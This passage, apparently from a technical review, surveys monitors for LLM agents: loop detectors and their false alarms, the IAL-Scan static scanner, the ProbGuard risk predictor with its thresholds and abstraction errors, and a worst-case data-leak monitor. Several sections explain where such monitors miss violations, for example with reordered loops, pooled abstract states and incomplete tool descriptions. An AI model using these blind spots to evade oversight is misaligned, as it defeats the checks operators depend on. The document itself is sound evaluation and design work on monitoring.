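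Exact repeats are common, especially when the agent has lost part of its history. With the full history, Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of its CodeGym runs. The rate rose to 57.3% when the software summarised older steps after the history exceeded 4,096 tokens, and to 64.7% when the limit was 2,048 tokens. To find out why, Chen and colleagues reconstructed 300 moments just after a summary and sampled the model's next action with and without the record of its latest call. The model repeated that call in 3.3% of samples when the record was present and in 48.8% when it was missing.

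A loop detector needs its own log of the run. In 32.1% of the runs with summarised histories, the software had already summarised every call that the agent went on to repeat. A detector that compared only the steps still in the agent's context would have missed these runs, which made up more than half of all looping runs.

Looping runs fail more often than other runs, but the gap depends on the model. With summarised histories, Qwen3-8B failed in 84.9% of its looping runs and 67.7% of the rest, while Gemini 3.1 Pro failed in 47.6% and 11.7%. A repeat is thus a much stronger warning sign for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which failed about four times as often in looping runs. Even so, 52.4% of its looping runs succeeded, so halting it at the first repeat would stop more runs that would have succeeded than failed.

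The cost of such a policy follows from the published percentages. Gemini 3.1 Pro attempted 300 tasks:

| | Failed | Succeeded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one exact repeat | 49 | 54 | 103 |
| No exact repeat | 23 | 174 | 197 |
| Total | 72 | 228 | 300 |

Treating the first repeat as a sign of failure would catch 49 of the 72 failures (68%) and raise a false alarm on 54 of the 228 successes (24%). Halting at that point would reduce the success rate from 76% to 58%.

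The loop rate alone is a poor measure of whether an agent has improved, because a change that increases looping can also improve results. Chen and colleagues normally had Qwen3-8B choose its most likely output at every point. When they made its choices more random, the loop rate rose from 57.3% to 63.3% and the success rate rose from 25.1% to 29.3%. They ran each task only once in the more random setting, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

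### Responding to an alarm

Chen and colleagues also tested ending Qwen3-8B's runs as soon as a detector found the agent stuck. The success rate fell from 25.1% to 21.7%, while the average number of steps fell only from 15.0 to 13.1. Reminding the model that it was stuck did not help either; the success rate was 23.7%.

Blocking exact duplicate calls was harmless but achieved little. The blocker refused to run a call that the agent had already made and returned the earlier result with a warning. The share of runs with loops among executed calls fell from 57.3% to 5.7%, but the agent still proposed a repeated call in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the blocker. The success rate barely changed, at 25.3%. Average tokens per task rose slightly, from 23,900 to 24,900, because the model still had to generate each refused call.

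A blocker of this kind could badly disrupt a coding task, because it has to act before the call runs and so can compare calls but not their results. In run A, the agent runs the same test command after each round of edits. The blocker would return the first result, five failures, every time, so the agent would never see that its fixes worked. A safer version would clear its list of earlier calls whenever the agent changed a file.

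Lee and Choi found that verbal warnings also had little effect on small desktop agents. When warned that it was in a loop, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B repeated exactly the same action 61.5% of the time. *CANDID* therefore chooses among alternative actions directly. Its loop recovery raised the success rate of the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B from 32.8% to 34.8% on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, with a limit of 50 steps per task.

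That gain depended on the number of repeats the detector allowed. When Lee and Choi lowered the threshold from three to two, the success rate dropped to 33.0%, barely above the rate without any loop recovery. They suggest that the more sensitive detector interrupted legitimate repetition. The confirmation step, in which the model judges whether it is stuck, did not prevent this.

Chen and colleagues reduce looping by training the agent on its own loops. They pair each looping action with the first later action in the same run that neither loops nor repeats the same call, then train the model to prefer the later action in the situation where it had looped. This requires no information about whether the run succeeded. After training on 8,000 such pairs, Qwen3-8B looped in 6.1% of runs and took 4.7 steps on average instead of 15.0. Its success rate hardly changed (25.9%), but that of the larger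 Qwen3-32B rose from 37.7% to 44.8%.

Training reduces loops partly by shortening runs, which leaves fewer chances to repeat a step. With a higher learning rate, the loop rate fell to 0.7%, but the agent took only 1.6 steps on average and its success rate dropped to 19.3%. Shorter runs don't explain the whole reduction, because the standard training also reduced the loop rate among runs of 11 to 20 steps, from 69.1% to 29.2%.

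### Repetition that is part of the work

Some tasks require an agent to repeat itself. An agent waiting for a long build may request the build's status every minute and receive "running" each time. These steps are identical under every signature that uses only the call and its output, whether the build is progressing or has hung. *DeLoop*'s rule would count the second request as a loop, and the OpenHands rule would raise an alarm at the fourth request if the agent's thought stayed the same. A developer can set a higher limit for status requests or record something else that shows progress, such as the size of the build log.

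If a server returns the same temporary error twice, a third attempt may also be sensible. But OpenHands has a lower threshold for repeated errors than for other repeated results. A better rule for temporary errors would account for how long the agent waited between attempts.

Rerunning tests causes fewer problems, because the result normally changes when the agent makes progress. Chen and colleagues classify a step as informative when it repeats a call but produces new output. However, new output doesn't guarantee progress. In runs with the full history, the odds of failure were 2.00 times as high when the agent had made at least one informative repeat as when it had made none. For exact loops, the ratio was 1.62. As with loops, hard tasks may explain part of this difference, but *DeLoop*'s signature doesn't cover a kind of repetition at least as closely associated with failure as the kind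 it detects.

Users of coding agents have also reported several false alarms. In *Long-running shell commands incorrectly trigger loop detection*, LyalinDotCom described a search through a large directory that caused Gemini CLI to warn of a potential loop. The command was slow but not repeating anything. LyalinDotCom argued that Gemini CLI should instead show a message that a long process was still running.

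Gemini CLI also asks a language model to judge whether the agent is looping, and this check produced false alarms as well. A contributor proposed giving the judging model the user's original request, because editing fifty files in the same way looks like a loop unless the judge knows that the user asked for it. In abstraction terms, the proposal adds the task to the information that the detector compares. Users who still get too many false alarms can turn loop detection off, but they then lose the correct alarms too.

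Some detectors look for repetition in a model's text, which can cause false alarms unrelated to the agent's actions. In *False positive in Agent Looping detection*, a user of the code editor Cursor reported that the editor had cut off an answer containing an internet address in binary form. The address was valid, but the detector flagged its long run of zeros as a loop. Other Cursor users reported alarms when a model wrote the same reasoning before different tool calls. A signature that included the calls would have distinguished those steps.

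### Loops that never repeat exactly

In the 2024 discussion *Fix/update controller is_stuck()*, developers of OpenHands, then called OpenDevin, considered how command IDs prevented exact matches. Each command had its own ID number, so two observations differed even if their text was the same. The developers agreed that the detector should compare only the content, and it now ignores IDs and event timestamps. This does not help when the content itself includes an irrelevant detail, such as the elapsed time in "5 failed in 12.41s", which a developer has to remove with a separate rule.

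Such a rule can easily remove too much. If it deleted every number from the test output, "5 failed" and "3 failed" would become identical, and the detector would raise a false alarm on run A. A safe rule has to distinguish the elapsed time from the number of failures, so it has to be specific to the tool.

A more general approach is to accept near matches, but these are common in successful runs too. Chen and colleagues counted near-duplicate calls, in which the agent used the same tool with different arguments and either the output was identical or the arguments had changed only slightly. With the full history, these calls occurred in 75.7% of Qwen3-8B's tasks, and the odds of failure in those tasks were 0.68 times the odds in the rest. An alarm on near-duplicates would therefore have gone off in most runs and, if anything, more often in successful ones. Switching back and forth between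 two sets of arguments within three calls was a stronger warning sign, with an odds ratio of 3.10, but it occurred in only 3.3% of tasks.

Lee and Choi's tolerance, which groups nearby clicks together, also showed no clear benefit. With a tolerance of zero, which requires identical coordinates, Qwen3-VL-8B's success rate averaged 36.9% over three trials. With the standard tolerance of 80, it averaged 34.8% over five. Lee and Choi attribute such differences to random variation between trials. One possible reason grouping didn't help is that this agent often repeated itself exactly, taking the same action as in the step before in 32.1% of its steps.

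Coarser action signatures also make it harder to recognise a way out of a loop. In 83.9% of the loops that Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B confirmed, the four alternatives it generated were all the same type of action, such as four clicks. They often differed in where to click or what to type, and in 47.7% of cases all four were distinct. A detector that compared only action types would have counted these alternatives as the same action.

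Detectors can also miss longer loops. *CANDID* looks for repeated patterns of at most four actions, and Lee and Choi acknowledge that it may miss longer or irregular cycles. *TIDE* detects cycles of any length, but only if the agent repeats the whole cycle exactly. An agent that repeatedly read the same six files, in a different order each time, would escape both rules. *DeLoop*'s rule ignores the order of steps, so it would catch the agent as soon as the agent reread an unchanged file.

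### Searching for loops in the code

A runtime detector can find a loop only after it has begun. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents IAL-Scan, a tool that checks an agent's source code before the agent runs, looking for places where the program could keep calling a model or a tool, or keep adding to its message history, without an effective limit. In one confirmed case, a program asked a model for a plan and repeated the request until it could parse the answer. If the model kept returning malformed plans, nothing would stop the program.

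IAL-Scan works in four stages:

1. It translates the code into a common format that records loops, model calls, tool calls, growing data and limits. This format covers eight agent frameworks, the software libraries with which developers build agents.
2. It builds a graph of which operations can follow which. The graph includes connections that the framework creates without an explicit loop in the code, such as the return from a tool to the model.
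3. It finds cycles in this graph that involve costly calls or growing data and checks whether a limit covers the whole cycle. An exit that depends on the model's output doesn't count as a limit. A cap on the turns of an inner agent doesn't count either if an outer loop can keep restarting that agent.
4. A language model reviews the remaining cases and removes those that it judges to be harmless.

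IAL-Scan reported 74 unbounded loops in 6,549 public repositories. Hou and colleagues reviewed them by hand and confirmed 68, in 47 projects. The other six loops had limits that the tool did not recognise. For example, two programs counted steps outside the loop body, and one relied on its framework's default limit of three iterations. These false alarms arose because the graph contained endless paths that the actual program could not follow, so they are the same kind of error as a some-trace alarm on a run that satisfies the property.

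IAL-Scan raised few false alarms only because of its final review. Without that review, it would have reported 340 loops, 272 of them false. The review was also the least stable part of the method. In three runs on the same 340 candidates, it kept 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed loops.

Hou and colleagues also examined 239 places in the code that at least one of two comparison methods based on language models had reported but IAL-Scan had not. They found seven unbounded loops that IAL-Scan had missed, mostly because it had not recognised how the program was put together. This count excludes any loops that all three methods missed.

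IAL-Scan and a runtime detector look for different faults. A program that stops after 30 steps has an effective limit, so IAL-Scan would not report it even if the agent spent all 30 steps reapplying one patch. Conversely, a program without a limit may finish promptly in every run. Hou and colleagues explicitly exclude cases where the agent makes no progress but the code gives no indication of it, as in runs B and C. A step limit still matters for such runs because it restricts how long any loop that the runtime detector misses can continue.

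## Predicting risk from hand-written predicates

Unlike a loop detector, which recognises a fault already under way, a risk predictor can raise an alarm before the agent has broken any rule. ProbGuard, which Wang and colleagues first presented in 2025 as *Pro2Guard*, predicts risk using hand-written predicates. It bases its forecast for any moment on all the recorded moments where the predicates had the same values, so the forecast will be poor if the predicates group moments badly.

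### From a safety rule to an alarm

One of Wang and colleagues' examples is a household robot that must never stay out of the kitchen for longer than a time limit T while the stove is on. ProbGuard turns this rule into a monitor in five steps:

1. It takes the predicates from the rule itself: "is the stove on?", "is the agent in the kitchen?" and "has the elapsed time reached T?".
2. It records many runs of the agent and replaces each concrete state with its three answers. An agent that has just left the kitchen with the stove on is in state (1, 0, 0), and (1, 0, 1) is the violation.
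3. It counts how often each abstract state follows each other one and converts the counts into probabilities. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current state.
4. From the chain, it calculates P_safe for each abstract state, the probability that a run continuing from there never reaches the violation.
5. During a new run, it looks up P_safe for the current abstract state and raises an alarm if the value is below a threshold θ. A higher θ makes the monitor stricter.

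In step 3, the estimated probability of moving from state i to state j is

P(j | i) = (nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ) if the transition is valid, and 0 otherwise.

Here nᵢⱼ is the number of recorded transitions from i to j, nᵢ is the total number out of i, and kᵢ is the number of states that can validly follow i. Adding 1 to each count, called Laplace smoothing, gives a small probability to transitions that could happen but are missing from the recordings. The designer specifies which transitions are valid. For example, an agent in the kitchen cannot have been away for time T one step later, so that transition keeps a probability of zero. Without this restriction, smoothing would give every state a nonzero probability of moving directly to a violation.

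Suppose the recordings contain 49 steps in which the agent was away with the stove on but still within the limit. At the next step, it was still away and within the limit 26 times, back in the kitchen 20 times and over the limit 3 times. With three valid successors, the smoothed probabilities are 27/52, 21/52 and 4/52. Each absence ends in either a return or a violation, so the risk for the current absence is 4/(4 + 21) = 0.16, and P_safe is 0.84 if we ignore later absences. A monitor would raise an alarm with θ = 0.9 but not with θ = 0.7.

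Smoothing has a larger effect on states with little data. Without it, the risk in this example would be 3/23, or 0.13. But if the recordings contained only one such step, and the agent then returned safely, smoothing would raise the estimated risk from zero to 1/3. Even the monitor with θ = 0.7 would then raise an alarm, although no recorded run had broken the rule.

ProbGuard can respond to an alarm by halting the agent or by adding a warning to its prompt. The warning contains the safety rule, the current abstract state and the dangerous transition with its probability. In one illustration, an agent plans to leave the kitchen with the stove on, and P_safe is 0.86, below the θ of 0.9. The warning prompts the agent to turn off the stove first but does not force it to.

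In an example from the 2025 version of the paper, an agent puts a metal fork in a microwave and then switches the microwave on. The estimated risk is 0.04 at the start and 0.34 once the fork is inside. With a permitted risk of 0.05, the monitor raises an alarm while the microwave is still off.

ProbGuard can calculate P_safe for every abstract state in advance, then look up forecasts as needed. This reduced the time per decision from about 430 milliseconds to less than 50, even with 32 abstract states.

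### Warnings and false alarms in tests

Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard on a driving simulator and on a simulated household robot. The driving software, Apollo, combines neural networks with hand-written control logic and does not use a language model. For each driving scenario, they learned a Markov chain from 30 traces. They measured how long before each violation P_safe first fell below θ. They also measured how often it fell below θ on safe traces from six other kinds of situation, such as pedestrian crossings and lane changes.

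| Rule broken in the scenario | Warning at θ = 0.3 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping at a yellow light | 15.84 s | 15.84 s | 15.84 s |
| Emergency stop at a red light (first scenario) | 13.41 s | 13.41 s | 13.41 s |
| Emergency stop at a red light (second scenario) | 0.01 s | 0.01 s | 15.15 s |
| Emergency stop at a red light (third scenario) | 6.22 s | 9.33 s | 21.06 s |
| No collision (first scenario) | 0.34 s | 1.76 s | 23.87 s |
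| No collision (second scenario) | 12.57 s | 23.02 s | 38.66 s |
| Yielding in a traffic jam | 0.77 s | 0.77 s | 0.77 s |
| **False alarms on safe traces** | **0%** | **75%** | **100%** |

ProbGuard warned before every violation, but at θ = 0.3, the only setting without false alarms, three of the seven average warning times were under a second. One was 0.01 seconds, less than the roughly 0.1 seconds the driving monitor needs for its calculation. The longest warnings came at θ = 0.7, but the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe trace at that setting, so the long warnings don't show that it can tell unsafe traces from safe ones.

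The yellow-light rule gives the car 10 seconds to stop, so the 15.84-second warning came almost six seconds before the situation that started this countdown. Wang and colleagues chose scenarios that lead to violations and learned each chain from traces of its scenario. The monitor may therefore have detected a scenario that usually ends in a violation, rather than anything wrong with the car's driving up to that point.

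They attribute the increase in false alarms mainly to the stricter threshold and partly to errors in the learned probabilities. The small number of abstract states probably makes the increase more abrupt. A monitor has at most one value of P_safe per abstract state, so raising θ changes nothing until it passes one of these values, and then the verdict changes for every situation in that abstract state. In a left-turn scenario, for example, P_safe was about 0.53 for a slow car with no priority traffic ahead and 0.43 when a vehicle with priority was ahead. Any threshold between 0.43 and 0.53 produces the same alarms in these two states.

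The household robot used GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, on tasks from SafeAgentBench, a benchmark of household hazards. Wang and colleagues again recorded 30 traces per task to learn the chains. They compared two responses to an alarm: halting the robot and prompting it to reconsider.

| Response to an alarm | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Halt, θ = 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
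| Halt, θ = 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Halt, θ = 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Halt, θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Prompt again, θ = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Halting at θ = 0.9 prevented almost all unsafe runs, but it reduced the completion rate by 49 percentage points and the unsafe rate by only 38. Prompting the robot again at the same threshold preserved about four-fifths of the completed tasks. This was nearly as many as halting at θ = 0.3 completed, with about half as many unsafe runs. The monitor's response matters as much as its threshold, because a false alarm that halts the robot ends the task, while an unnecessary prompt may add only a few steps.

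### Two situations in one abstract state

Neither a better threshold nor a gentler response corrects a forecast that combines different situations. Suppose the robot leaves the kitchen with the stove on for one of two reasons. In 80% of absences, it is fetching an ingredient, and the risk that it stays away too long is 0.05. In the other 20%, it has started another task elsewhere, and the risk is 0.60. The three predicates have the same answers in both situations, so the monitor sees one abstract state with the pooled risk

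0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.16.

P_safe is therefore 0.84 for every absence, although the true values are 0.95 and 0.40. At θ = 0.9, the monitor raises an alarm in both situations, even when the robot is only fetching an ingredient. At θ = 0.7, it raises no alarm, so it misses the dangerous situation. The table shows the errors in 1,000 absences, of which 160 end in a violation.

| Monitor | Alarms | False alarms | Missed violations |
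|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled state, θ = 0.9 | 1,000 | 840 | 0 |
| Pooled state, θ = 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 160 |
| Separate states, θ = 0.7 or 0.9 | 200 | 80 | 40 |

No other threshold would help, because any θ above 0.84 gives the first row and any θ at or below 0.84 gives the second. With separate states, any θ above 0.40 and up to 0.95 gives the third row. The remaining errors occur because the outcome varies within each situation.

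This kind of fault is easy to overlook. More traces would only bring the estimate closer to 0.16, and checking the forecast against outcomes would not reveal the problem, because 16% of absences in this state end in a violation. The pooled figure also depends on the mix of tasks. If the robot's owner assigned more work outside the kitchen, so that the two situations became equally common, the risk would rise to 0.325 even though the robot's behaviour in each situation stayed the same.

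The missing predicate here is something like "does the robot's current task continue in the kitchen?". It is not in the safety rule because the rule defines a violation, not what makes one likely. Predicates taken from the rule are therefore enough for the monitor to recognise a violation, but may not be enough to predict one. Wang and colleagues list better ways to find predicates as future work, and *TriCEGAR* learns them from traces.

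### When merging is harmless

Some merges lose nothing that a risk predictor needs. A sufficient condition is that any two concrete states in the same group have the same probability of moving to each group. For all c and c′ in one group, and for every group G,

Σ P(d | c) = Σ P(d | c′), where both sums run over all concrete states d in G.

A Markov chain that meets this condition is called lumpable with respect to the grouping. The states c and c′ may lead to different concrete states, as long as their total probabilities of moving to each group are equal. In a lumpable chain, if no group contains both violating and non-violating states, all states in a group have the same risk of a violation. Their risk within one step is the same because they have equal probabilities of moving to each violating group. Their risk within two steps depends only on the probability of moving to each group and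 the one-step risk there, so it is also the same, and the argument extends to any number of steps.

The robot's absences fail this test. The three predicates group both kinds of absence together, but the robot is more likely to move from an absence to the violation when it is working elsewhere than when it is fetching an ingredient.

Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, classified such conditions for Markov decision processes, which are Markov chains with actions and rewards. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, summarise the five types. They differ in what the merged states must have in common:

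- the probabilities and rewards of the next step, which Li and colleagues call model-irrelevance and which corresponds to lumpability;
- the long-term value of each action under every policy, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions;
- the long-term value of each action under the best policy;
- the best action and its value;
- only the best action.

Each condition permits more merging than the one before it. Walsh and colleagues report that under the first four conditions, planning in the merged model still finds a policy that is optimal in the original problem, but under the last it can fail. In their small grid world, the horizontal position alone determines the best action everywhere, yet an algorithm that plans using only that position finds a worse policy.

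A monitor can fail in a similar way if its designer merges all states that deserve an alarm into one group and all other states into another. The correct decision is the same throughout each group, but the probabilities learned after merging may lead to the wrong one. For example, a moderate-risk state may lead only to the least dangerous states in the alarm group. The merged chain would calculate that state's risk as if it led to an average member of the group, which could cause a false alarm.

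Lumpability is stricter than necessary if the monitor only has to estimate the eventual risk. Hutter (2014), in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*, showed that the merged states need not form a Markov process, as long as the solution can be written as a function of them. For a risk predictor, this means that merging states with equal risk is harmless even if their next steps differ. Take two states that are equally common:

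- From the first, the agent moves half the time to a state with a risk of 0.60 and otherwise finishes safely, so the risk is 0.30.
- From the second, it commits a violation at the next step 30% of the time and otherwise finishes safely, so the risk is again 0.30.

The merged state leads to the 0.60 state 25% of the time and directly to a violation 15% of the time. Its calculated risk is 0.25 × 0.60 + 0.15 = 0.30, which is correct for both original states. But the merge loses information about timing, because a violation can follow immediately from the second state but not from the first. A designer who wants to know how much time is left to intervene still needs to separate them.

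### Time hidden in a yes-or-no question

A second problem in the stove example is that the predicate "has the elapsed time reached T?" is false both when the robot has just left and when it has almost run out of time. The risk is very different at these two moments, but the chain doesn't record how long the robot has been away.

Suppose the limit is ten minutes and the robot has a 20% chance of returning in each minute. When it leaves, the chance that it will still be away after ten minutes is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. With one minute left, that chance is 0.80. The chain learned from the three predicates puts all ten minutes in one state and assigns each the same 2.4% chance of a violation, so its risk estimate for the current absence stays at 0.11. A monitor with θ = 0.9 raises an alarm as soon as the robot leaves, though 89% of absences end safely. A monitor with θ = 0.7 raises no alarm even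 when one minute is left.

The solution is to include the remaining time in the state. Wang and colleagues do this for traffic rules of the form "whenever a trigger occurs, the response must follow within K steps". They add a countdown that works as follows:

1. It is idle until the trigger occurs without the response, and then starts at K.
2. It decreases by one at each step without the response.
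3. If the response occurs, it becomes idle again.
4. If it has reached zero and the response still does not occur, it moves to a permanent "violation" state.

One rule requires a car to start moving within 10 seconds of a green light if no priority vehicle or pedestrian is in the way. The simulator updates the car's controls every 0.1 seconds, so K is 100. The monitor calculates P_safe for each combination of abstract traffic state and countdown value.

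For the stove, the trigger would be leaving the kitchen with the stove on, and the response would be returning or turning the stove off. A countdown in minutes would give the correct risk throughout the absence in the example above. With θ = 0.7, the monitor would raise an alarm after five minutes, when the risk reaches 0.33, and the robot would still have half of the permitted time to return.

A countdown can require many more states. With K = 100, it has 103 positions, including "idle" and "violation", and the monitor may need each position for every abstract traffic state. But these combinations do not require more training data, because the countdown follows a fixed rule and the probabilities still come only from the traffic chain.

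This saving is valid only if the chance of a response does not depend on how long the agent has waited. That is true in the stove example, where the robot has the same 20% chance of returning in each minute. It would not be true if a robot that had been away for eight minutes was probably stuck behind a closed door. The countdown would correctly show two minutes left, but the chain would overestimate the chance of a return. Correcting this would require separate probabilities for different waiting times or a predicate for the closed door.

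### What the sampling guarantee covers

ProbGuard's estimates have a statistical guarantee. If the agent's abstract states form a Markov chain, then with enough traces the estimated probability of staying safe is within ε of the true probability, with confidence of at least 1 − δ. Wang and colleagues calculate the number of traces needed for an error of at most 0.1 (ε = 0.1) with at least 95% confidence (δ = 0.05).

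The guarantee has two forms. The weaker form covers only the property that the monitor checks. It uses unsmoothed frequencies and requires 185 to 1,016 traces in the driving tests. The stronger form covers a whole class of properties, including ones the designer has not yet thought of. It uses smoothing and requires 530 to about 100,000 traces for the household tasks. For driving, it requires so many traces that Wang and colleagues consider it impractical.

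Driving is harder because the car's abstract state rarely changes, which makes the estimated risk very sensitive to small errors in the transition probabilities. Suppose a car stays in the same state with probability 0.9998 per step and otherwise moves to safety or to a collision, each with probability 0.0001. The risk of a collision is one half. If the estimates are instead 0.00015 for safety and 0.00005 for a collision, each is wrong by only 0.00005, but the estimated risk falls to one quarter. In the driving models, the chance of staying in the same state was above 99.9%, and errors could grow by a factor of between 10 million and 100 million. The required number of observations increases with the square of this factor.

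Plain frequencies avoid this drawback, but they give zero probability to any transition that never occurs in the traces, which is the problem smoothing was meant to solve. A dangerous state can therefore appear safe because no recorded run went wrong from there.

All the tests used 30 traces per scenario or task, far fewer than either form requires. Wang and colleagues say they wanted to test whether the monitor was useful with little data, not to certify its models. With 30 independent runs, a standard statistical bound guarantees only that an estimate is within about 0.25 of the true probability, with 95% confidence. If the estimate is 0.5, the true probability could therefore be below θ = 0.3 or above θ = 0.7.

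Collecting more traces would reduce this error but not the error from a poor grouping. *Abstraction Selection in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2015) calls the first estimation error, which is lower for coarser abstractions, and the second approximation error, which is lower for finer ones. The guarantee limits only estimation error. It compares the learned chain with a supposed true chain over the same abstract states, but no such chain exists if the agent's behaviour depends on something those states omit. In the example of the two absences, a million traces would estimate the 0.16 very accurately, but the monitor would still make the same mistakes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover an inadequate abstraction.

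### Tracking the policy state directly

A monitor can avoid learned transition probabilities if it has a model of what each tool does. Before each tool call, the monitor in Solko-Breslin and colleagues' June 2026 paper computes the resulting state, and it blocks the call if the upper bound on the risk is too high.

Their example is an agent that prepares a file for an outside company. The file a.txt contains sensitive data with a probability of 0.9, and b.txt with a probability of 0.2. The agent runs a redaction tool on a.txt, which fails with a probability of 0.1. It then combines the result with b.txt, copies the combined file and tries to send the copy. The monitor follows the sensitive data through each step:

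1. The redacted file is sensitive only if a.txt was sensitive and the redaction failed. The probability of both is at most the smaller of 0.9 and 0.1, which is 0.1.
2. The combined file is sensitive if the redacted file or b.txt is. The probability is at most 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3.
3. Copying changes nothing, so the risk of sending sensitive data is at most 30%.

The monitor assumes the worst possible relationship between the three uncertain facts, because the redaction tool may fail on the kind of data that a.txt contains. This matters if the policy blocks transfers with a risk of 30% or more, because a monitor that assumed the facts were independent would calculate a risk of 27.2% and allow this transfer.

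The exact worst case quickly becomes too slow to calculate for longer runs, because the number of possible combinations doubles with each additional fact. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore use an approximation that tracks only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts. They prove that its result is never lower than the exact worst case, so it may block a call unnecessarily but never allows one that the exact calculation would block.

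Solko-Breslin and colleagues tested the approximation on 197 runs from a benchmark of terminal commands and 377 runs of agents that use tools, leaving out runs that were too complex for the exact calculation. With a risk limit of 50%, the approximation made the same decisions as the exact calculation in both sets. On the terminal commands, a method that assumed independence missed about 30% of the calls that the exact calculation blocked. The approximation took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average. However, the researchers generated the initial probabilities at random and used the exact worst case as the correct answer, so the test measured how closely the approximation matched the exact calculation, not how many real leaks the monitor would prevent.

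ProbGuard estimates what the agent is likely to do later, while the method of Solko-Breslin and colleagues assesses the call that the agent is about to make. Their method therefore cannot warn of a leak several steps ahead. But it does not depend on how often past runs went wrong, so it cannot mistakenly apply the average risk of several situations to each of them. Its state contains a separate entry for every file, which it updates according to the agent's actual calls.

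The main drawback is false alarms on long runs. Each time the agent combines files, the monitor must assume the worst possible relationship between their risks, and after many steps the bound can approach 100% even if every initial probability was small. Information about how the risks are related can lower the bound. Without it, the monitor may have to ask the user to approve more and more calls, and Solko-Breslin and colleagues warn that users may tire of checking them.

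The method also depends on hand-written descriptions of the tools. These are simple for a command that copies a file, but some of the terminal commands in the tests were ambiguous because they ran other commands. Many agents also write and run their own scripts, whose effects nobody can describe in advance. If a description omits a way data can move between files, the calculated bound may be too low, and the proof does not rule out this error.

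## How many states the recorded traces can support

Splitting an abstract state can correct a misleading forecast, as it did for the robot's two kinds of absence. But each of the resulting states has fewer recorded visits than the original, so the estimates of what follows it are less reliable. A fixed set of traces therefore limits how much detail a designer can add.

### The cost of a split

Suppose a state has n independent recorded visits, and the true probability of a particular next step is p. The typical error in the estimated probability is √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.5 and 400 visits, this is 0.025. If the designer splits the state into 16 equally common ones, each has 25 visits and the typical error rises to 0.1. Restoring the original precision would take 16 times as many traces. Cho and colleagues prove a bound on the error across all of a state's next-step probabilities together,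 and this bound also shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

A split is worth making if the situations it separates differ in risk by more than the estimation error it adds. For the robot's absences, the two risks were 5% and 60%, and the pooled risk was 16%. Suppose the recordings contain 100 absences, 20 of them of the dangerous kind. The split clearly helps here, because a separate estimate from those 20 has a typical error of 11 percentage points, while the pooled figure understates their risk by 44.

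If the true risks were 15% and 20%, the pooled figure would still be 16%, only 4 percentage points too low for the riskier kind. A separate estimate from 20 absences would typically be off by 9 points, so the designer should leave the two kinds merged. A separate estimate would need about 100 absences of the riskier kind to be as accurate as the pooled figure.

These calculations assume that visits are independent. An agent that returns to its editor 50 times in one run provides less information than 50 agents that each open the editor once. *Statistical Estimation of Ergodic Markov Chain Kernel over Discrete State Space* (Wolfer, 2018) studies how much data it takes to learn a Markov chain from a single long run. The amount depends on the number of states, the required precision and how quickly the effect of the starting state fades.

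### One state per activity

Cho and colleagues turn each message in a trace into an activity symbol before they merge histories by their last activity. If the message calls a tool, the symbol is the tool's name. Otherwise, it is an action label or a command, or, if the message has neither, the sender's role and the type of content. For the coding agent SWE-agent, they group 175 raw commands into a few categories, such as search and edit, and end up with 24 symbols.

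Take a run with the activities user, search, edit, search, execute. Its prefix tree has six nodes:

| Node | History so far | State after merging |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (none) | start |
| 1 | user | user |
| 2 | user, search | search |
| 3 | user, search, edit | edit |
| 4 | user, search, edit, search | search |
| 5 | user, search, edit, search, execute | execute |

Nodes 2 and 4 both end in a search, so they become one state. The automaton can now go from search to edit and back, or from search to execute. It therefore accepts runs that nobody recorded, such as executing right after the first search or alternating between searching and editing a hundred times. This lets it follow new runs, but it also puts an agent's hundredth search in the same state as its first.

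With many traces, the result has one state per activity plus the start state, so SWE-agent's 24 symbols give 25 states. A final step removes each transition that occurred only once across all traces, unless the state it leaves has no other outgoing transition. Building the SWE-agent automaton took about a tenth of a second.

Finding which transitions exist takes relatively few traces. Cho and colleagues calculate that 693 independent runs are enough to observe all 51 of SWE-agent's transitions with 95% confidence, if each occurs in at least 1% of runs. This calculation does not measure how accurate the estimated transition probabilities are.

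### Other ways to merge histories

Older algorithms also start from a prefix tree but compare what can follow each node. As von Berg and Aichernig (2025), in *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning*, explain, merging two nodes also forces a merge of the nodes they lead to by the same event, because the automaton would otherwise have two possible next states. A single merge can therefore set off many others. Three well-known algorithms, which *Passive Model Learning of Visibly Deterministic Context-free Grammars* (2025) contrasts, differ in when they allow one:

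- RPNI merges two nodes if the result is consistent with all examples of sequences that should and should not occur.
- k-Tails merges nodes that have the same possible continuations for the next k steps.
- Alergia merges nodes if a statistical test finds no significant difference in how often each continuation follows.

Cho and colleagues ran all three on the same activity sequences. The table shows the number of states on five of their datasets.

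| Dataset | Last activity | Alergia | k-Tails, k = 1 | k-Tails, k = 2 | RPNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith (coding) | 10 | 10 | 23 | 54 | 11,631 |
| SWE-agent (coding) | 25 | 35 | 75 | 333 | 59,510 |
| WebArena (web tasks) | 25 | 149 | 25 | 164 | 382 |
| AgentNet (desktop tasks) | 25 | 45 | 25 | 1,544 | 62,495 |
| tau2-bench telecom (customer service) | 43 | 75 | 211 | timed out | 63,897 |

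They then used cross-entropy to measure how well some of these automata predict the agent's next activity. Cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the activity that came next. Lower is better, and one bit corresponds to a probability of one half. Across five datasets, the last-activity automaton averaged 0.93 bits, plain activity frequencies, which ignore the current state, averaged 2.44, and RPNI's automata averaged 3.40. Despite having thousands of states, RPNI's automata predicted worse on average than plain frequencies, though they did better on one of the five datasets.

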